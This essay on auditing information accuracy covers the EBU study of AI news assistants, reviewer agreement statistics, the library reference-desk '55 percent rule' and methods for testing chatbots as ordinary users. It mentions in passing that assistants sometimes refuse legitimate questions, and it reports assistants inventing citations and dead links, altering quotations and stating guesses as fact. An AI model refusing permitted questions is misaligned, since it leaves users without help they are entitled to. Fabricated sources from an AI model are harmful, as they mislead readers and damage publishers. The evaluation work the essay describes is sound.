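Gemini came last overall by a wide margin, yet it had the fewest significant factual issues. Its lead over Perplexity on facts is small enough to be due to chance, but its six-point lead over ChatGPT is less likely to be. The EBU's main accuracy figure doesn't show this difference because it combines facts with quotations, on which Gemini did worst. All four assistants fall between 18% and 22% on the combined figure.

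Gemini's 76% therefore comes almost entirely from sourcing problems. It gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers, and the study counted this alone as a significant issue. In 54%, the journalists found phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to the broadcaster's content. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

The wording of the questions may have encouraged the habit. Each began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed it only by naming the broadcaster, without using its articles. Few ordinary users add such an instruction, so they may meet the problem less often than the 72% rate in the study. Gemini's missing links matter little to somebody who only wants to know whether Türkiye is in the EU, but a student who has to cite a source would do better with Perplexity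 or Copilot.

### Faults that printed encyclopedias did not have

The five criteria are too broad to identify what a company should repair. A companion document, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), divides the faults into 38 types in seven groups. Sourcing has 14 types and accuracy has eight. The other groups cover quotations, context, opinion, editorialisation and "operational" faults, such as refusing a legitimate question or replying in the wrong language.

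Many of these error types would also apply to an encyclopedia. For example, Copilot's answer gave NATO's membership as 30, based on a 2023 article, but NATO had 32 members by the time of the question. Britannica's readers met the same kind of error whenever an article had gone out of date. But four of the types have no close counterpart in print.

One type of error is the invented citation. ChatGPT supported an answer about Tesla with links to articles on the website of the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, whose online team confirmed that the articles did not exist. A contributor to an encyclopedia may cite the wrong page, but a language model can generate a plausible web address for a page that doesn't exist, just as it generates any other text. Invented links can also harm the publisher. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK pointed out that people who follow a dead link on a polarising subject may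 think NRK has removed the article.

Another type of error is the altered quotation. The trade union leader Sharon Graham had said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity's answer quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". Encyclopedias misquote people too, but usually through a copying mistake. Perplexity changed most of the words but kept the meaning, so a reviewer who checks only the meaning would miss the error.

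An overconfident tone is a fault because readers use tone to judge how far to trust a statement. An encyclopedia's editors have time to decide where the evidence is thin and add "probably" there. A chatbot may state a guess as confidently as a well-documented fact. When the Portuguese journalists asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini's answer called this a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

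The last of the four faults is changing an answer to suit the wording of the question, which a printed page cannot do. The EBU's evidence for it is thin. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT's answer named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT named the European Union. The difference may come from the products rather than the wording. A proper test would put both versions of the question to the same assistant several times. The EBU calls its examples of this fault suggestive, because the study did not set out to ask leading questions.

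The 38 types also overlap. In one answer, ChatGPT linked to a non-existent Wikipedia article about the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040. The toolkit lists this under fabricated facts, because the answer implied a policy that does not exist, but it would fit equally well under invented links. The overlap does no harm in a guide to what can go wrong, but it makes counts inconsistent, because one auditor would record a single error where another would record two. A workable rule is to note every type that applies but count the fault once, under the type that matters most to the reader. The EBU did not face this problem because its journalists rated answers on the five criteria and described the significant issues in their own words. For the same reason, it has no frequencies for most of the 38 types.

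### Measuring whether reviewers agree

A grade such as "significant" is useful only if different reviewers apply it in the same way. In the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers to the core questions, so if the differences were due to chance alone, most broadcasters' shares would have fallen between 36% and 54%. The rest of the spread may come partly from the assistants working better in some languages than in others, and partly from differences in how strictly the journalists graded.

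The organisers gave the journalists written and video instructions with examples of each grade, and project teams checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue. This check removes unfounded criticisms but will seldom reveal an error that the reviewer overlooked. The EBU published no measure of how often two journalists would grade the same answer alike.

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa. Suppose that reviewers A and B both grade the same 100 answers.

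| | B: significant | B: not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: significant | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A: not significant | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 answers, so the observed agreement *P*ₒ is 0.85. But they would often agree even if they graded at random. A calls 25% of answers significant and B 20%, so by chance they would both say "significant" 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the time and both say "not significant" 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time. The chance agreement *P*ₑ is therefore 0.65. *A Test of Reliability*, a study of whether physicians agree in their diagnoses, gives the formula:

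κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. The reviewers achieved 57% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Whether a kappa of 0.57 is good enough is a matter of convention. It is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement between doctors, uses this scale but describes its categories as arbitrary. *A Test of Reliability* uses a stricter scale, on which 0.57 is "weak". An auditor should publish the whole table along with kappa, so that readers don't have to rely on the label.

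The table also matters because kappa depends on how common the errors are. Suppose that A and B grade 100 answers from a better chatbot. Both find a significant error in two answers, A alone finds one in eight others, and B alone in another seven. They again agree on 85 answers, but chance alone would now produce about 83 agreements, and kappa falls to 0.13. They agree that 83 answers have no significant error, but they agree on only two of the 17 that at least one of them flagged. For this reason, the overview *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values from different studies. As chatbots improve and serious errors become rarer, auditors will need more doubly graded answers to show that their reviewers agree on which answers contain serious errors.

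When the three grades are "none", "some" and "significant", it makes sense to treat a disagreement between "some" and "significant" as smaller than one between "none" and "significant". A weighted kappa does this by giving partial credit when calculating both observed and chance agreement. For instance, two reviewers who are one grade apart might get half a point.

Kappa also requires both reviewers to grade the same fixed set of items. The EBU's scheme meets this condition, because journalists had to rate every answer on each criterion. Nature's did not, because its reviewers searched the articles freely, and the number of places they judged to be correct is unknown. Four of the EBU's broadcasters asked their questions in English, so the organisers could have had two of them grade the same 50 or 100 answers. This would have been slow, since journalists reported that a single answer could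 take several hours to check, but it would have shown how much of the gap between 26% and 67% was due to the graders. Even with a high kappa, the grades could still be wrong, because two journalists can share the same mistaken belief.

### Choosing severity weights

Grades leave the reader with several numbers per source. To rank the sources, an auditor can combine the grades into one score by giving each a weight. If *n*₁ answers have minor issues, *n*₂ have significant ones and the source gave *N* answers, the score per 100 answers is

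100 × (*n*₁ + *w* × *n*₂) / *N*

where *w* is the number of minor issues that the auditor considers as bad as one significant issue. The EBU did not calculate such a score, but its counts for factual accuracy show how much depends on *w*. A lower score is better.

| Assistant | Some issues | Significant issues | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 214 | 135 | 51 | 131 |
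| Copilot | 182 | 124 | 45 | 119 |
| Gemini | 244 | 94 | 50 | 106 |
| Perplexity | 200 | 111 | 46 | 111 |

With equal weights, Copilot has the best score and Gemini the second worst. If a significant issue counts five times as much, Gemini is best and Copilot drops to third. Gemini overtakes Copilot when the weight, *w*, is just above 2. No statistical test can determine whether the right weight is 1.5 or 5, because that depends on how much the errors harm the people who rely on the source.

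An auditor should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results, publish the unweighted counts, and show whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights. ChatGPT comes last in both columns, so its position is fairly safe. Anyone claiming that Gemini is more accurate than Copilot should state the weight used alongside the claim.

An auditor can also grade seriousness with two separate marks, one for how wrong a statement is and another for the harm likely to follow if somebody acts on it. The EBU tested whether an error could materially mislead the reader, which concerns the size of the false belief and not its consequences. A wrong number of host countries for the World Cup misleads the reader completely but does almost no harm. Perplexity told Czech users that the law prohibits surrogacy, when Czech law neither prohibits nor permits it, and a couple might change their plans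 because of that answer.

### Why omissions are the hardest to count

Every text leaves out almost everything, so a reviewer has to decide what the text should have contained before calling something an omission. This makes omissions harder to check than false sentences, which one reviewer can mark and another can look up.

Experts and editors often disagree about whether an omission is an error. Nature's reviewer wanted Britannica's article on the Nobel Prize to mention that Carl von Ossietzky received the 1935 Peace Prize in 1936. Encyclopædia Britannica replied that this would have distracted readers at that point and that the fact was in its biography of Ossietzky. The reviewer of its 825-word article on the physicist Paul Dirac objected that it omitted some areas of his work, and Britannica answered that the article was meant to explain only his most significant contributions. Both disputes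 are about what an article should include, so checking facts would not resolve them.

Some omissions change the meaning of what remains. ChatGPT told the Belgian journalists that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of ChatGPT's answer would think that climate change had intensified 11% of the events analysed, when the correct figure was 86%. The toolkit classes this as an omission, although it could equally be classed as a misleading statement or a factual error, since the 219 events had not all been analysed. An auditor who reports omissions separately needs a rule for such cases, or the number of omissions will depend on how each reviewer tends to classify them.

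Answer length also complicates the count. Copilot had significant issues with context in 23% of its answers, about twice the rate of the other assistants, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to its short answers. A company could lower that figure by making every answer longer. The auditor should report answer length alongside omissions, so that readers don't mistake brevity for carelessness.

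The most reliable remedy is to list the essential points before reading any answers, as the superconductivity experts did when they listed ten kinds of evidence for one of their questions. For the question about the Myanmar earthquake, the list might include the latest confirmed death toll, its date, and a warning that early estimates were forecasts. The reviewer then marks each point as present or absent, which makes omissions about as easy to count as false statements, and two reviewers can use kappa to measure their agreement. People may still disagree about what belongs on the list, but they can debate it before they know which source will lose points.

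## Testing library reference desks with undisclosed questions

An auditor can test a library reference desk only by asking its staff questions, and staff who know they are being tested may search harder than usual. The American library researcher Terence Crowley avoided this problem in 1967 by having people pose as ordinary patrons when they questioned libraries. He and Thomas Childers published two of these unobtrusive tests, both of public libraries, in 1971.

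Twenty years later, Childers (1991), in *Scouting the perimeters of unobtrusive study of reference*, could draw on more than sixty such tests.

### From question to score

The auditor writes questions, finds the answers and usually checks that the library owns a source that contains them. People who pose as patrons, called proxies, then telephone or visit the library, ask the questions and write down what the staff tell them. The auditor scores the replies against the answer key.

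Short factual questions suit this method best. Every proxy can ask them in the same way, the librarian seldom needs to ask what the patron means, and graders rarely disagree about the answer. The auditor still needs grading rules. If a proxy asks for the postal abbreviation for Alaska, the auditor must decide whether "a, k" is enough or whether the librarian also has to say that both letters are capitalized and that there is no full stop.

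Visits are harder to score than telephone calls because a librarian may lead the patron to a book instead of giving the answer. Elzy, Nourie and colleagues used a 15-point scale to account for this in *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library* (1991). In April 1989, they had 20 students put questions to 19 librarians at Illinois State University, ten questions to each librarian. A complete and correct answer earned 15 points, and leading the student to a single source that contained it earned 14. A librarian who found nothing and suggested nothing got 5 points, and one who gave a wrong answer got none.

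The librarians earned full marks in 58 of the 190 encounters, or 31%. The success rate is 58% if it includes encounters in which the librarian led, pointed or referred the student to a source with the answer. It rises to 67% if partial answers and sensible referrals to the catalogue or another floor also count.

Elzy and colleagues scored a wrong answer below no answer because they thought it did the student more harm. They later concluded that the scale should have given zero for no answer and a negative score for a wrong one. Most other auditors of reference desks reported only the share of correct answers.

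### The 55 percent rule

The best-known test is by Peter Hernon and Charles McClure, who published it in *Library Journal* in 1986. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) describes its design and results. Hernon and McClure chose 26 libraries, one public and one academic in each city, from the 1,400 that received United States government publications. They wrote 15 questions that staff could answer from these publications. Over four months, library science students from the universities of Arizona and Oklahoma asked all 15 at each library, 390 questions in total.

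The staff answered 241 correctly, or 62%. Government documents librarians got 65% right and general reference librarians got 59%. This gap is weak evidence that the specialists were better. With so few questions, two equally good groups would differ by this much by chance about one time in four. The two groups also received different questions, seven for one and eight for the other, so one set may have been easier.

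In the 149 failures, the staff gave wrong information 96 times, said only that they didn't know 30 times, and wrongly claimed 23 times that the library had no source with the answer. About a quarter of all the questions therefore got wrong answers, which is worse than the overall score of 62% suggests. The staff referred the proxy to somebody else in only 17% of the encounters.

Hernon and McClure also timed the staff. Encounters lasted three to five minutes on average, whatever the question. Two-thirds of the correct answers came within three minutes and 89% within five. A longer search might not have produced more correct answers, since the questions that staff gave up on may have been the hardest. At Illinois State, Elzy and colleagues found almost no correlation between the minutes a librarian spent with a student and the accuracy of the result.

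Hernon and McClure based the "55 percent rule" on their 1986 test, which found 62% accuracy, and on earlier unobtrusive tests, which found between 50% and 62%. They concluded that reference librarians answer about 55% of factual and bibliographic questions correctly. A bibliographic question asks, for example, for the details of a publication or whether the library has it. Different researchers had run the tests with different questions in different libraries, and nobody had drawn a sample from all the questions that patrons ask.

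Hernon and McClure nevertheless asked whether, if trained professionals could answer no more than 60% of factual questions, libraries should keep spending so much on reference desks or work harder to improve the answers.

### Whether staff do better when they know

The case for deceiving library staff depends on whether they behave differently when they know they are being tested. Weech and Goldhor (1982), in *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries*, tested this by asking staff the same 30 questions both openly and covertly. The staff answered a larger share correctly when they knew about the evaluation, a difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

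The effect was small, however. Woodard (1989), in *The Effectiveness of an Information Desk Staffed by Graduate Students and Nonprofessionals*, calls it slight. Weech and Goldhor's study was a pilot in five libraries, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size elsewhere.

In both studies in Frances Benham and Ronald Powell's *Success in answering reference questions* (1987), the librarians knew they were being tested, yet their accuracy was about 55%, the same as in the covert telephone tests. But the questions were different from those in the covert tests, and if they were harder, they could have hidden any benefit from knowing about the test. Weech and Goldhor held the questions constant, so their contrary result is a better guide to the effect of observation. Still, the similar scores suggest that secrecy alone cannot explain the low accuracy in the covert tests.

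### What retraining did in Maryland

The Maryland State Department of Education used unobtrusive tests to find out what distinguished good reference work from bad, and then whether training helped. Dyson, who worked for the department, describes the project in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service* (1999). In 1983, proxies asked the same 40 "moderately difficult" questions at 60 branches of 22 public library systems, half in person and half by telephone. Staff answered about 55% of the 2,400 questions correctly.

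The department then looked for what distinguished the encounters that produced correct answers. Librarians were correct more often when they worked out what the patron wanted, took an interest in the question and followed up afterwards. The size of the reference collection, the number of staff, how busy the desk was and how long the encounter took were not associated with correct answers. The department built a three-day workshop around those librarian behaviours and trained more than 200 staff from 14 systems. Colleagues then coached one another to make the new habits last.

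In a second survey of the same 60 branches, trained staff answered more than 77% of the questions correctly and untrained staff 60%. Without the untrained group, the department might have credited the workshop with the whole rise from the 1983 average of 55%. Untrained staff also scored somewhat above that average, so the difference of about 17 points between the two groups is a more reasonable estimate of the workshop's effect.

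Even this estimate assumes that the two groups were alike before the training. Dyson attributes the difference to the workshop, but she does not mention assigning staff to it at random, and libraries that sent staff may have been more eager to improve. Hernon and McClure also tested library staff before and after training and found no effect. The two results can both be right, since the Maryland workshop was long and came with coaching, but they do not support a general claim that training raises accuracy.

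The department repeated the survey until 1994 and asked more than 11,000 questions in all. Dyson reports that the lowest-scoring library system in 1994 did better than the highest-scoring one in 1983. This is an impressive improvement if the questions were equally hard in both years.

### The questions that the tests left out

Jo Bell Whitlatch, a library director at San José State University, objected that the tests covered only a small part of reference work. For *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (1989), she collected questionnaires from the librarian and the patron for 257 encounters at five academic libraries in California. Only 11% of the questions were factual and 18% bibliographic. In the other 71%, patrons mostly wanted material on a subject or help using reference works.

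The share of short factual questions varies with the kind of library. Childers estimated that they make up roughly an eighth of what reference desks receive, but a count in one public library found that they made up 54% of telephone queries. The objection is therefore strongest for university libraries, where students often need several good sources for an essay rather than a single answer.

Whitlatch also disputed Hernon and McClure's view that factual questions are easier than average. Her librarians rated their familiarity with each question's subject from 1 (complete) to 7 (none), and averaged 3.6 for factual questions and 2.9 for all others. They also used the sources for factual questions less often than those for other questions. If factual questions are harder for staff, a low score on them may understate how well the desk does the rest of its work. But only 29 of her questions were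 factual, and the patrons who asked them were the most likely to report finding everything they needed.

Her third criticism concerned the proxies. A student with an essay to write can explain the assignment and object when a book doesn't help, but a proxy has no essay and must not give away the answer. In Whitlatch's data, patrons who told the librarian how well the answer met their need were somewhat more likely to succeed. She took this as a sign that the proxies' restraint may lower the scores. Success could also have prompted the feedback, since a patron who has just found the right book has good reason to say so.

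Hernon and McClure replied later in 1989 that factual and bibliographic questions obviously do not represent all reference questions, and that unobtrusive testing had only ever measured particular parts of the service. They pointed out that researchers using other methods, including Benham and Powell, had obtained similar results. They also complained that Whitlatch gave no evidence that her own questionnaires were reliable.

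The reply defends the tests well, because the 55 percent rule, as they had worded it, covered only factual and bibliographic questions. The reply is a weaker defence of their suggestion that libraries reconsider their spending on reference desks, because that decision depends on all the work the desks do. Whitlatch herself did not want to abandon the method. She proposed that auditors use questions that patrons had recently asked, have experienced librarians identify suitable sources, and give credit for sending a patron to the right source.

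### Correct answers and satisfied patrons

Other critics argued that patrons want more from a librarian than a correct answer. In a study published in 1989, Joan Durrance sent library science students to reference desks and asked them afterwards whether they would go back to the same person with another question. Between 60% and 64% said they would.

Jardine (1995), in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, asked real patrons at the University at Albany in New York State a similar question. Of the 100 who completed her survey, 99 said they would return to the same librarian. About a quarter of those who received a satisfactory answer were less than "very satisfied" with the librarian, while five of the six who did not receive one were "very satisfied".

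The librarians at Albany knew about the survey, and a student handed out the forms from behind their desk. Jardine considered whether they had been friendlier than usual but thought they were too busy for that. The gap between her 99% and Durrance's 60–64% may have other causes. Durrance's students visited many libraries and were trained to judge reference work, while Albany's patrons were judging librarians whose help they might soon need again.

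These studies show that satisfaction differs from correctness, so it cannot replace an accuracy score. Patrons usually ask because they do not know the answer, so they may be content with a wrong one from a friendly librarian. In a test that Patsy Hansel reported in 1987, a library answered 75% of the questions correctly, but the proxies were satisfied with the service 90% of the time and would have recommended the library 97% of the time.

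Norlin (2000), in *Reference Evaluation*, found the same pattern at the University of Arizona, where more than a hundred students took questions from their own research to the desk without revealing that they were evaluating it. Staff who followed up with a student always received higher marks overall, even when their answer was incorrect. A library that relied on such ratings would learn which staff made students feel welcome, but could fail to notice that a pleasant librarian often gave wrong answers.

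### How the choice of questions sets the score

The most damaging criticism of the 55 percent rule came from Andrew Hubbertz in 2005. He noticed that researchers tested their questions beforehand and discarded those that almost every library or almost no library could answer. This is sensible if the aim is to tell good libraries from bad ones, but a test made up of the remaining questions will produce a middling score however good the libraries are. *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (Agosto and Anderton, 2007) quotes him as saying "easier questions and the scores go up, harder questions and the scores go down".

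Suppose a desk receives 100 questions, of which 60 are easy, 30 moderate and 10 hard. It answers 95% of the easy ones correctly, 55% of the moderate ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its accuracy for the day is

(60 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.10) / 100 = 74.5%

An auditor who uses only moderate questions will report 55%. Suppose a second library is identical except that it answers 65% of the moderate questions. It will score ten points higher on the test but only three points higher on all the questions it receives in a day. The test ranks the two libraries correctly but exaggerates the difference between them.

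Published scores vary in this way. Partin asked rural public libraries questions such as "What is a nautical mile?" and found 81% of the answers correct. Dilevko and Dolan telephoned 21 Canadian public libraries with questions about matters in the news, such as whether it was legal to sell a certain petrol additive, and found 34% correct. Agosto and Anderton telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five easy questions, including the date of Valentine's Day and the population of Montana. Staff answered 117 of the 125 calls (94%) correctly.

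These scores come from different libraries, so differences in staff skill may explain part of the range. Woodard's 1987 test rules out that explanation because it used a single information desk at the University of Illinois. Proxies asked questions that real patrons had asked the year before, chosen in equal numbers from five categories. The table shows the 164 usable results.

| Type of question | Asked | Correct | Share correct |
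|---|---|---|---|
| Directions within the library | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| Procedures, such as renewing a loan | 33 | 24 | 73% |
| Brief facts | 34 | 20 | 59% |
| Whether the library has a given work | 35 | 20 | 57% |
| Material on a subject | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| All | 164 | 102 | 62% |

The desk would have scored 79% with only the first two types of question and 51% with only the last three. The overall score of 62% does not measure the desk's everyday accuracy, because patrons do not ask the five types in equal numbers. The staff, mostly students, had instructions to pass difficult questions to the main reference desk, and they immediately did so with nine of the 28 subject questions. Counting those referrals as correct handling doubles the low score for subject questions to 64%.

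Hubbertz concluded that auditors should give every library the same questions and use the results only to compare libraries or ways of organising the service. By that standard, the Maryland comparison of trained and untrained staff is more useful than the 55 percent rule. If the second survey's questions were easy, they were easy for both groups, so the 17-point gap is still some evidence of the training's effect.

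These tests can also be used for more than comparison. Hubbertz's argument rules out estimating absolute rates from questions chosen for their difficulty, but an auditor who draws questions at random from a desk's own records can estimate how often that desk is right, if someone can establish the correct answers.

### Accuracy on questions that patrons really asked

Libraries began answering questions by online chat around 2000, and the software kept transcripts. Researchers could then grade answers to real questions without sending anyone to ask them. Arnold and Kaske (2005) graded the answers to 419 questions from the University of Maryland's chat service and found 92% correct. According to the summary in *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), a blog post by a Princeton University librarian, 41% of the questions were about the library's own policies and procedures, and only 14% were brief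 factual questions. Staff ought to know their own library's rules, so the result is little evidence for or against the 55 percent rule, which never covered such questions.

Radford and Connaway (2013), in *Not Dead Yet!*, took random samples of transcripts from an international chat service and picked out the fact-based questions. Librarians gave correct and complete answers, with a source, to 78% of these questions in 2004–2006 and to 90% in 2010. This standard is stricter than that of most unobtrusive tests because an answer without a source did not qualify. When Agosto and Anderton telephoned with easy questions, staff named no source in 69% of the calls.

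The percentages do not cover every factual question. The earlier sample contained 243, but 141 good answers are 78% of only about 180. If the other 60 or so patrons all left without a good answer, the rate for 2004–2006 would fall to 58%, close to the old rule. The same calculation for 2010 gives 84%, so the missing questions could change the later figure much less.

Even with that allowance, the 2010 result is well above 55%. Part of the difference probably comes from easy questions, which nobody had removed. Part may come from better tools, since a chat librarian in 2010 could search the web while a documents librarian in 1986 mainly had printed indexes. Separating these causes would have required asking librarians the 1986 questions again, because the transcripts aren't enough.

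### The ethics of deceiving staff

A proxy lies to a librarian who has not agreed to take part and who spends time on a question nobody needs answered. In *Alternatives to Deception*, the Princeton librarian calls this fraud and argues that a research article of uncertain value does not justify it. Bruce Jensen, writing in 2004, objected in particular to fake questions in online services, because researchers could study the transcripts instead. He accepted them at the physical desk, where he thought researchers needed them to see the service from the patron's side. The Princeton librarian rejects them there too, and recommends observing staff openly, using criteria they help write, over a long enough period that they get used to it and behave normally.

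At three to five minutes each, Hernon and McClure's 15 questions took up only about an hour at each library. The deception is harder to excuse. Its defenders argue that staff who serve the public can expect scrutiny of their work, and that the results matter to everyone who relies on their answers. This argument is stronger when the results are published as a score for a whole library than when they are kept in a secret file on one employee.

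Several auditors reduced the harm of undisclosed testing without abandoning it. Maryland's library systems chose whether to take part. Woodard obtained approval from her university's ethics board and kept the staff anonymous, which reassured proxies who had felt uneasy about the deception. Elzy and colleagues had the library tell its librarians in January 1989 that a test would take place sometime that year and would not affect their annual evaluations. A few objected at first but accepted the test when they learned more about it. The librarians still did not know which students at the desk in April were part of it.

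## Testing chatbots as an ordinary user would

Posing as an ordinary user lets an auditor get the answers that ordinary users get, even though a chatbot has no staff to deceive. At a reference desk, a proxy had little to decide beyond whether to telephone or visit. With a chatbot, the auditor has to choose the product, the account, the wording and language of the question, the apparent location and the follow-up questions, and each choice can change the score.

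### The public product and the developer interface

Most people use a chatbot through its website or app. Auditors often use the application programming interface (API) instead, which lets their own program send questions to the model and save the replies. This is faster, but it bypasses whatever the company has added to the public product, such as hidden instructions, filters or stored information about the user.

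Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared answers given through the API with answers given through the chatbot interface. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through each route. They started a new chat for every question, switched off memory, and submitted each question through both routes within seconds. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the API answers were slightly more consistent between runs.

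The gap between API and website scores varied a lot from test to test. On a test of common-sense reading, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website than through the API. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly lower than Haiku on the website.

The test closest to reference work was AA-Omniscience, which covers factual knowledge in many subjects. Scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the two routes ranked the seven systems almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means the same order). On a general-knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. An auditor can therefore use the API to identify a much better product, but shouldn't use it to rank products with similar scores.

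To imitate the website, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their API questions for five of the systems. The average gap between the website and the API, regardless of which did better, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Part of the gap may come from the companies running different versions of a model on the two routes, which outsiders can't check. The researchers also switched off web search, or told Gemini not to use it, so their results apply to answers from memory.

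The choice of route came into dispute before the United States midterm elections of November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR on a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). In the test, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews.

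In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the errors could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

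Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

The objection has little effect on the overall error rate. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, leaving Claude out would lower the rate only from about 14% to 11%. The objection matters much more for Claude's own score. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, all three Claude models did slightly worse on the website than through the API, which makes it less likely that the API caused Claude's high error rate. But their comparison did not include election questions, and a safeguard that sends voters to an official website might help with those. Such features can make a large difference. In *LLM Spirals of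 Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, ChatGPT with GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API.

IFPG's reply addresses the right question, but how much it proves depends on the size of the comparison. With 50 questions through each route, an auditor would usually notice if Claude's error rate fell from one in three to one in ten on the website, but could easily miss a fall to one in four. The most convincing reply would be to publish the paired results, graded by people who did not know which route each answer came from.

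An auditor can avoid the dispute by testing the website from the start. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the sites. At that pace, 400 questions take about a working day. If a site's terms of service restrict automated questioning, as they may, somebody has to type the questions by hand.

### A fresh account and a used one

A librarian at a reference desk usually doesn't know the proxy, but a chatbot may have stored details from a user's earlier conversations. Auditors therefore usually open a new account or switch the memory off. This makes the test easier to repeat, but regular users rarely ask questions from an account with no stored history.

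For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Angelina Wang, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts. The answers varied more than those the researchers obtained through the API. On a question about which companies to recommend, for example, 93% of the API answers included Tesla, compared with 35% of those from users' accounts. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, the answers from users' accounts included all four options.

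These results don't show how often a stored history changes the answer to a plain factual question. Nine of the 13 questions asked for recommendations, and the researchers had picked the other four because the answers to them already varied. The users also used the public product while the researchers used the API, so stored history may explain only part of the difference.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026), a more recent experiment, isolates the effect of memory better. A long stored memory alone raised how often Gemini's answers left out information needed for a decision from 16% to 40%. An audit that uses only fresh accounts could therefore make Gemini's answers look more complete than those its daily users get. The auditor can run the whole test on fresh accounts, repeat part of it on accounts with a prepared history, and report the two scores separately.

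A chatbot's answer might also depend on who seems to be asking. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, found no evidence that models treated library users differently by race or ethnicity, and only minor evidence of stereotyping against women in one model. These findings are reassuring about equal treatment, but a model that treats users equally can still give them all wrong answers.

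### Wording, location and language

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models on election questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 questions that an ordinary voter might ask, with advice from current and former election officials. They also wrote five leading questions per state that contained or hinted at a false or misleading claim. In June 2026, they asked each model every question in English and Spanish, with web search switched on, and collected 2,400 answers.

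One example shows how much the wording of a question matters. Utah requires voters to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, chatbots mentioned the signature check in ten of 12 answers. Of the 36 answers to three other questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those nine explained that a ballot without it could still count.

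An auditor who turns each fact in the answer key into a direct question will therefore overestimate how well a chatbot serves people who don't know what to ask. The Utah voter most at risk has never heard of the number. It's safer to start from questions people have actually asked.

Auditors also have to leave the place name out of some questions to test whether a chatbot can infer where the user is. A voter in Ohio may type "When is the deadline to register?" and rely on the chatbot to work out the state. De la Fuente and colleagues made their queries appear to come from the state concerned, but nearly every question also named the state.

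The language of the question also made a large difference. The table shows the results for the ordinary voters' questions, 900 in each language. An answer counted as complete only if it included the deadlines, exceptions and other details that a voter would need.

| Answer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Most of the 16-point gap between English and Spanish came from answers that were correct but incomplete. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by post in a given state, the models gave an accurate and complete answer only 42% of the time, 35 points below their rate in English. The gap also differed between models. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT in this test, scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and 38%.

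Part of the gap may come from differences between the questions. The English question about postal voting in Michigan also asked whether voters had to request a ballot before every election. The Spanish version left this out, which could lead to shorter answers. One such mismatch can't explain a gap of 16 points, but a second translator should translate the questions back into the original language before the test begins to catch errors like this.

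The grading was fairly careful. Seven analysts graded the answers after a language model had flagged possible faults. They then compared 300 English and Spanish answers side by side, choosing the pairs whose grades differed most. This is a good way to find differences caused by grading mistakes, but it would miss pairs that had wrongly received the same grade.

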